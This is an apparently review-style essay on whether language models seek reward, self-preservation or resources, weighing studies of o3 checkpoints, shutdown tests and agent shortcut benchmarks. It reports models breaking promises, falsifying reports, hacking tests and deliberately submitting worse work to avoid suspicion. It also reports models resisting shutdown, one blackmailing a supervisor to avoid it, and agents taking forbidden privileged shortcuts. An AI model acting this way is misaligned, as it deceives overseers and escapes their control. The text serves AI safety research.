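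## Do current models act on what they believe is rewarded?

In the running example, direct reinforcement took about 27 million episodes to get the agent to ask for extra computing time on half its jobs. An agent that works out what its grader rewards, and acts on it, needs none of those episodes. If it concludes that graders slightly favour agents that ask for resources, it can start asking on the next job, even if training never rewarded a request, and it can stop as soon as it concludes that graders dislike requests.

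*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, a test script in an evaluation or a monitor after release. A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking, since habits can produce the rewarded behaviour without any idea of a grader. A model may also seek reward in one setting, such as coding tasks with visible tests, but not in ordinary conversation.

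### Moving the coin

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want. The 2022 CoinRun agent described earlier posed a simpler version of this problem, because running to the end of the level earned the reward until researchers moved the coin. Training on levels with the coin elsewhere would normally correct such a mistake, but Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against a reward-seeker. A model that predicts its grader well will also score highly in every new training environment.

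They therefore change what the model believes about the grader. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, set in a world where some claim is true. The researchers then train the model they are studying on these documents, as developers do with ordinary text. For example, the claim might be that graders give Python code higher scores when it builds lists with comprehensions (compact one-line expressions) instead of for-loops. The documents describe what graders reward but never what AI models do, so the model can't simply copy a described behaviour.

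Planting one claim at a time didn't work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and they then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that serves users could similarly take the grader's preference as a clue to what users like. So each model now gets documents about two parties with opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The measure is the gap

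rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them.

The gap ranges from +100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader to −100 for one that always follows users. Other versions replace users with OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law called the "Digital Code Clarity Act".

The preferences concern trivial choices between comprehensions and loops, single and double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Python treats both kinds of quotation mark alike, so a model has no reason to switch except to suit someone's taste. Earlier training is also unlikely to have rewarded switching in both directions.

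However, the planted documents describe strong and consistent preferences. One claims that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of code-quality checks. The study therefore shows that models can act on beliefs about trivial choices, but not that they would act on a belief that one choice earns 2% more. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with documents that state a smaller difference in score.

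To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the party each copy was trained to please, and the grader-pleasing copy favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean in that direction. Changes in the gap are probably more reliable than its absolute size.

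### A gap that grows during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one training run of o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 modified copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of parties, coding preference and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

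Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers' estimated probability of growth rounds to 1.000 in all three cases. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew as well (probability 0.980).

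Results varied a good deal between task sets. On short Python tasks, the probability that the gap grew was at least 0.99 against every opponent. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability was only 0.171 against users, so that gap probably shrank. On a set of standard programming exercises, the probabilities were between 0.60 and 0.81, which is weak evidence of growth.

These probabilities account for chance differences between answers but not between training runs, and Højmark and colleagues studied only one run of o3. They did retrain a smaller model five times on resampled documents, and its rate of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. That is reassuring, but any two of the samples shared more than 80% of their documents.

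The later checkpoints also mentioned the planted information more often in their reasoning, so they might simply have remembered it better. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the probability that the average gap still grew was at least 0.997 against each opponent. The filter left very little data, though, keeping at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the task sets.

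When the models recalled a preference, it was almost always the grader's. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalls that graders like single quotation marks and never mentions that the leadership wants double ones. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model forgetting the other party's preference rather than deciding against it. But what a model recalls may depend on whom it tries to please. The copy trained to please the leadership gave the leadership's preference correctly in nearly every answer and EU law's in only 27%. After training on the documents about EU law alone, it recalled that preference every time. Either way, the model does what it believes the grader favours.

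Training a model to hack its rewards widened the gap much more. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to hack. The planted documents never mention test files, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general than editing them, perhaps to pay attention to whatever determines its score.

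### Promises and falsified reports

Højmark and colleagues also tested a consequential preference, between finishing a task and being honest. In one test, the model can finish its coding task only with a file-editing tool that requires special permissions. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The planted documents describe a grader that rewards finishing tasks at all costs and leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

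The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% when it believed that they reward honesty. The late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so the gap is 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint, give or take about 7, and 78 for the late one, give or take about 5. Changing the believed reward from honesty to finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by 2 in the early checkpoint and by 68 in the late one. The natural policy gradient at a margin of 0.02 would need about 210 units of time to change the odds of an action by a factor of 68.

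Believing that graders reward finishing the task hardly changed the late checkpoint's behaviour, since it already broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Believing that graders reward honesty made it far more honest. This is partly encouraging for instrumental behaviour, because a reward-seeker will avoid a useful step if it expects graders to penalize it, but its restraint then depends on that belief. In a second task, where the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the late checkpoint also responded to the belief much more strongly than the early one.

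### Do released models do this?

The study can't show whether safety training removed the tendency from the released version of o3. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b is partial evidence that the tendency can survive such training, since OpenAI released it after safety training and it still had an average gap of 33 points on comprehensions. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points, but the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have had little relevance to a model from another company.

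Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources than planting them through training. GPT-5.5, a safety-trained OpenAI model, followed the grader over the leadership by 19 points and over users by 40. When the researchers added a short label that made the task look like a puzzle about hidden bugs, the gaps fell to −9 and −5. Models that suspect a test may do what they think the tester wants, which is why the researchers prefer planted beliefs. Even planted beliefs may stop working once models can recognize them as artificial. The researchers found only one clear case of such suspicion in a search of about 80,000 of their transcripts, though a model could have doubts without writing them down.

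Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on grader awareness that the model doesn't put into words during training. Højmark and colleagues describe an incident from the same card in which a model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, snapshots from early in training speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They stress that noticing a grader is not the same as seeking reward, but regard the findings as consistent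 with their own.

In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic went further and suppressed the model's awareness of the grader. A reader quotes the card at length in the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the forum version of the study. Anthropic found this awareness mainly in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. Most of it looked like a passive belief that someone would score the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be deliberately satisfying the grader. Suppressing the internal representation of this awareness reduced three behaviours that graders encouraged and lowered the model's reward.

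When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of the grader, the behaviours that diminished were mostly habits of style and presentation, and there was no great increase in misaligned behaviour. These habits are better evidence about small advantages than a dramatic failure would be, since the model appears to have used its awareness to collect minor gains. But the intervention came after training, so it doesn't show whether the awareness created the habits or only came to trigger them. The representations of this awareness were also less active in ordinary use. Making the training environments look more like ordinary use changed some of the coding habits but reduced the awareness only modestly, so something other than awareness must also be involved.

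Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. This is reward hacking by a released model, but on its own it doesn't show what the model was aiming for.

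### Is reward the aim?

Turner argues that reward hacking doesn't show that a model aims at reward. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the term in 2016 to cover both tampering with the reward signal and finding unintended solutions, and Turner counts nearly every hack seen so far as an unintended solution. He adds that a model's written reasoning can't establish whether it aims at reward either. If a model writes that a step will bring "higher reward", it may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want reward for some further purpose, or want reward itself.

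The planted beliefs are good evidence that models mean more by "reward" than doing the job well. If that were all they meant, a false claim about which quotation marks a grader prefers shouldn't outweigh an equally detailed claim about what users want. A grader's preferences might also carry information about quality. Some of the documents present comprehensions as a sign of expertise, so a model might have written them because it now thought they were better code. But the documents about the other parties also give reasons for their preferences, and it is hard to see why this effect would grow so much over the o3 run.

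Imitation is harder to rule out. A model that has read that clever AI systems chase reward might imitate them, and it would respond to the planted documents just as a model with its own interest in reward would. The tendency grew during the run, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened it, wherever it came from. That fits Turner's revised view of models that have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

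To count as a true reward optimizer under Turner's demanding test, a model must choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and the tendency must come from ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues' experiments don't make the model choose between reward and the task. In the coding-style tests, the model completes the task whichever style it picks, and in the promise test, breaking the promise both finishes the task and pleases the grader.

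In the closest case, a prompt asks for a random odd number but also contains a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4, choosing the reward over the task. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The model also did not try to change the grader.

They also don't separate wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, because both lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present. In the running example, the difference would matter after release, when nothing scores the jobs. An agent that wanted only approval would then have no reason to ask for extra computing time, but one that had sought approval to protect some other aim might want the time more than before, because it could now spend it on that aim.

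## Does training on ordinary tasks increase self-preservation and resource-seeking?

Reinforcement learning can teach small agents to protect themselves or gather useful objects without any reward for doing so. But in the experiments that show this most clearly, the gains from these behaviors were large, and learning could take many millions of episodes. The evidence on language models is weaker and mixed. In OLMo-3, an open model with public checkpoints, answers containing reasoning about things like evading shutdown became more common before reinforcement learning began and much less common by the end of it.

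### An off switch that lowers the reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small grid worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Its path crosses a square that freezes it half the time. A frozen agent keeps losing 1 per step until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can also take a detour over a button that disables the freezing. The designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone, because people sometimes need to stop a robot.

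According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same world, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12. An agent that presses the button therefore earns 38 every time. An agent that ignores it earns 42 in half its episodes and −100 in the other half, or −29 on average. Pressing the button thus earns 67 points more on average, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

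Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each, or between 10,000 and about 83,000 episodes. A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to protect itself by pressing the button, even for a margin of 67 points. Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action, did not. When the agent froze, the program replaced the agent's chosen move with a different one, and Rainbow attributed the bad result to the replacement, so it never learned that its own choice of route led to the loss.

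Neither agent could have reasoned about being switched off, since each was a small network that saw only the grid. A2C's behaviour is a clear case of direct reinforcement, but the advantage was large, at 67 points. If the square froze the agent with probability q, ignoring the button would earn 42 − 142q on average, so pressing it would earn more only when q is above 2.8%. At 3%, the margin would be 0.26 points. By the earlier formula for two actions, plain policy gradient would take about 260 times as long to learn to press the button with that margin as with a margin of 67 points.

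### Boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching the boxes and ramps in the environment.

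The agents used the boxes and ramps anyway. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. After 380 million episodes in all, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Locking up the ramps is close to the kind of resource-seeking people worry about, because the hiders take control of tools only to keep them from their opponents.

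A working strategy gave a large advantage. An episode has 144 scored steps, so a shelter that hides everyone throughout can be worth up to 288 points to a team that would otherwise be seen at every step. But moving one box gains almost nothing until the hiders can finish the shelter, just as extra computing time is useless to an agent that can't yet use it. Baker and colleagues likewise think learning took so long because the reward was not directly aligned with the behaviour.

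Noise in the training updates may have mattered too. With the usual batch size of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents needed 132 million episodes to reach the stage where hiders lock up the ramps. Halving the batch hardly changed the number of episodes needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached that stage. Smaller batches make each update noisier, although they can also disrupt training in other ways.

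The agents seem to have learned habits tied to the game more than a general understanding of how boxes can be used. Baker and colleagues replaced the last layer of the trained agents' networks, then gave the agents five new tasks. The agents learned three of the tasks better than agents starting from scratch. But agents that had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch.

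### Gains that arrive after the scoring

A gain that arrives after an episode is scored adds nothing to the training signal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether agents ignore such gains. The agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowered the current reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperated would earn 0 per step, and one that always defected would earn −0.5. The training algorithm credited each action only with the reward from the same step, so it should have taught the agent to defect.

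With plain policy gradient, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. Selection favoured learners whose earlier actions had put them in a better position for the next step.

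An agent can also learn to act in ways that increase later reward without planning ahead. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, led to mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs of 3,000 steps, and in longer runs the behaviour persisted for 50,000 steps. Because an agent usually repeats its last action, it usually cooperates just after having cooperated, when its earlier choice has raised the reward. The estimate wrongly attributes that increase to the current choice. Without a particular starting point, the agents always defected.

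Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that gets more accurate if its users become easier to predict. Across 20 trials, recommenders that used population-based training were more accurate and changed the simulated users' interests more than those that didn't. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

None of these effects came from a small advantage, since the loss of 0.5 and the later gain of 1 are as large as the other rewards in the game. But developers who compare training runs and continue the best one are doing a slow version of population-based training, so they could also favour agents that save resources for later episodes, though much more weakly, because they compare few runs and rarely repeat the selection thousands of times. Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment,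 so that one learner's investment benefited another. Cooperation then fell almost to the level of plain training, though in one set-up learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving learners did not work for the news recommender.

### One language model, sixteen checkpoints

Yufei He and colleagues designed InstrumentalEval (2025) to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 written scenarios cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, training data and safety training.

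Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided the problem by testing 16 checkpoints of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, and finally by RLVR. Every checkpoint responded to the same 76 scenarios. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses scoring at least 0.5 as instrumental.

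| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 75 | 40.8% | 29.0–51.3% |
| Step 100 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7% |
| Step 125 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
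| Step 350 | 36.8% | 26.3–47.4% |
| Step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6% |
| Step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a decline, but most of the rise came from preference training, before RLVR began. During the first 450 steps of RLVR, the rate stayed between 34% and 41% at every checkpoint except step 200, where it peaked. That peak may be partly chance, since the rate was 34.2% at the previous checkpoint and 38.2% at the next. The later decline is more convincing because the rate fell at each of the last five checkpoints.

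The intervals are wide because a single answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The intervals for the supervised and final models overlap, but both models answered the same scenarios, so we can compare their answers one by one. Between these two checkpoints, 13 answers stopped being instrumental and 3 became instrumental. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. After preference training, 18 answers became instrumental and 8 stopped being instrumental. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

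Alparslan and colleagues ran two significance tests on the fall from the supervised to the final model, but they report different p-values in the abstract (0.015 and 0.03) and the body (0.009 and 0.02). The tests described in the body look only for a decrease. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double the body's p-values, to 0.018 and 0.04. All of these values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't reverse the conclusion, but it is unclear which analysis is correct.

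The ratings are a bigger worry. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, scored the same answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of them on average. Agreement was lowest at step 200, at 55%, and highest for the final model, at 88%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the final answers are easier to classify. But at nine checkpoints, including the supervised and final ones, the agreement rate exactly equals 100% minus the share of answers that GPT-4o counted as instrumental, and at most of the others it is within four points. We would see this pattern if Gemini had counted almost no answers as instrumental at any checkpoint. The judges would then agree more at the end because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers, and the rise and fall would exist only in GPT-4o's ratings. The researchers recommend having people rate a sample of the answers, which would help settle this.

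They also checked whether harmful-sounding scenarios explained the pattern. Features of the wording accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores, and adjusting for harmful wording left the fall unchanged. In a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% in the final model. They did not test the checkpoints between them.

The test measures what a model writes about an imagined situation. The model has no tools, so it can't copy itself or block a shutdown. Some scenarios also invite the answers that count against it. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks for its plans, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. OLMo-3-Think reasons before it answers, so if its reasoning grew longer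 during training, some answers from late in training may have ended before they reached a plan.

The result is weak evidence on whether training directly reinforces self-preservation or resource-seeking, because RLVR rewards correct answers to tasks such as mathematics problems. Hiding from overseers or copying itself would hardly help the model solve these, so the advantage from such behaviours was probably close to zero. The study is better evidence on whether such training produces a general goal or habit that appears elsewhere. It apparently produced none in this model, or at least none that showed in its answers. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR narrows a model's answers to the kinds of reasoning that the checker rewards.

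Training on human preferences may have a different effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. This fits the rise in OLMo-3 after preference training. People may reward a show of determination to finish a task, which a program that checks arithmetic can't detect.

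### Models that keep working when told to stop

More recent experiments let models act. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, each model learned that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

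Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if doing so interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Critics attribute much of the original result to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with three leading models and told them exactly how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. The models stopped resisting, and they also didn't resist when told that the shutdown would let someone replace them with a more capable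 model. A model that wanted to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this, so the result is good evidence that these models were trying to finish the task and had misjudged what the user wanted.

Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it kept resisting after two explicit instructions. But the instructions didn't tell it how to comply, and in the DeepMind experiment that information made the difference. Thorstad adds that the study covers a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came largely from one model. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doesn't think this shows they would do so when it could cause a catastrophe.

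The advantage of avoiding shutdown in this experiment was large, since a model that shuts down can't solve any of the remaining problems. The origin of the behaviour is less clear. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade's researchers suspect it came from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. In such training, a model that works around an obstacle and finishes gets the reward, while one that stops gets nothing. Training could therefore strongly reinforce finishing tasks even if it never included a shutdown notice.

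But a model could have behaved the same way just by reasoning about its instructions. It had a task to finish and a script in the way, so it would work around the script until told not to. Schlatter and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't separate these explanations. Running the same test on successive checkpoints of one model would help. o3 would be a good choice, because Højmark and colleagues found that its later checkpoints responded more strongly to the belief that graders reward finishing the task.

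In a more dramatic conflict set up by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios like this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates this and a related study as weak evidence of self-preservation. This is because the models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company rather than themselves, and because the only way to keep pursuing their goal in these scenarios was to do something harmful.

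The review also notes that neither study tested subtler behaviour, such as acquiring resources or taking precautions long in advance. Avoiding immediate shutdown is as large an instrumental advantage as an agent can gain, so a model's response to a shutdown threat is weak evidence about whether it would ask for slightly more computing time than it needs.

### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to ordinary conditions. It tested ten models on seven tasks an AI assistant might do at a company, such as preparing a software release or saving a training run before a cost-control system ends it. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget, using an account with higher privileges or disabling the cost control. In most versions of the tasks, company rules forbid the shortcut.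 A program checks the state of the system afterwards, so the results don't depend on the models' own reports.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in about 17% of their runs, accounting for two-thirds of these cases, while the other eight models took it in about 2%. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

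This pattern fits an agent that pursues large advantages and mostly ignores small ones. The models seldom took the shortcut when the official procedure was open, where it mainly saved time and trouble. When the procedure was blocked, they couldn't complete the task without it. But the rules forbade the shortcut in both cases, so a model that would otherwise take a small advantage may have passed this one up because of the rule. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not attribute the behaviour to any cause. They tested finished models, and their benchmark can't show whether a model was acting on something it had learned about reward.

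The request for extra computing time in the running example breaks no rule. In four of the seven tasks, the official procedure allows the model to ask for more time or quota, and the researchers do not count such requests as shortcuts. The 5.1% rate therefore excludes the mildest form of resource-seeking. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have published the full records of the runs, so anyone could count how often the models asked for an extension and how often they needed one.
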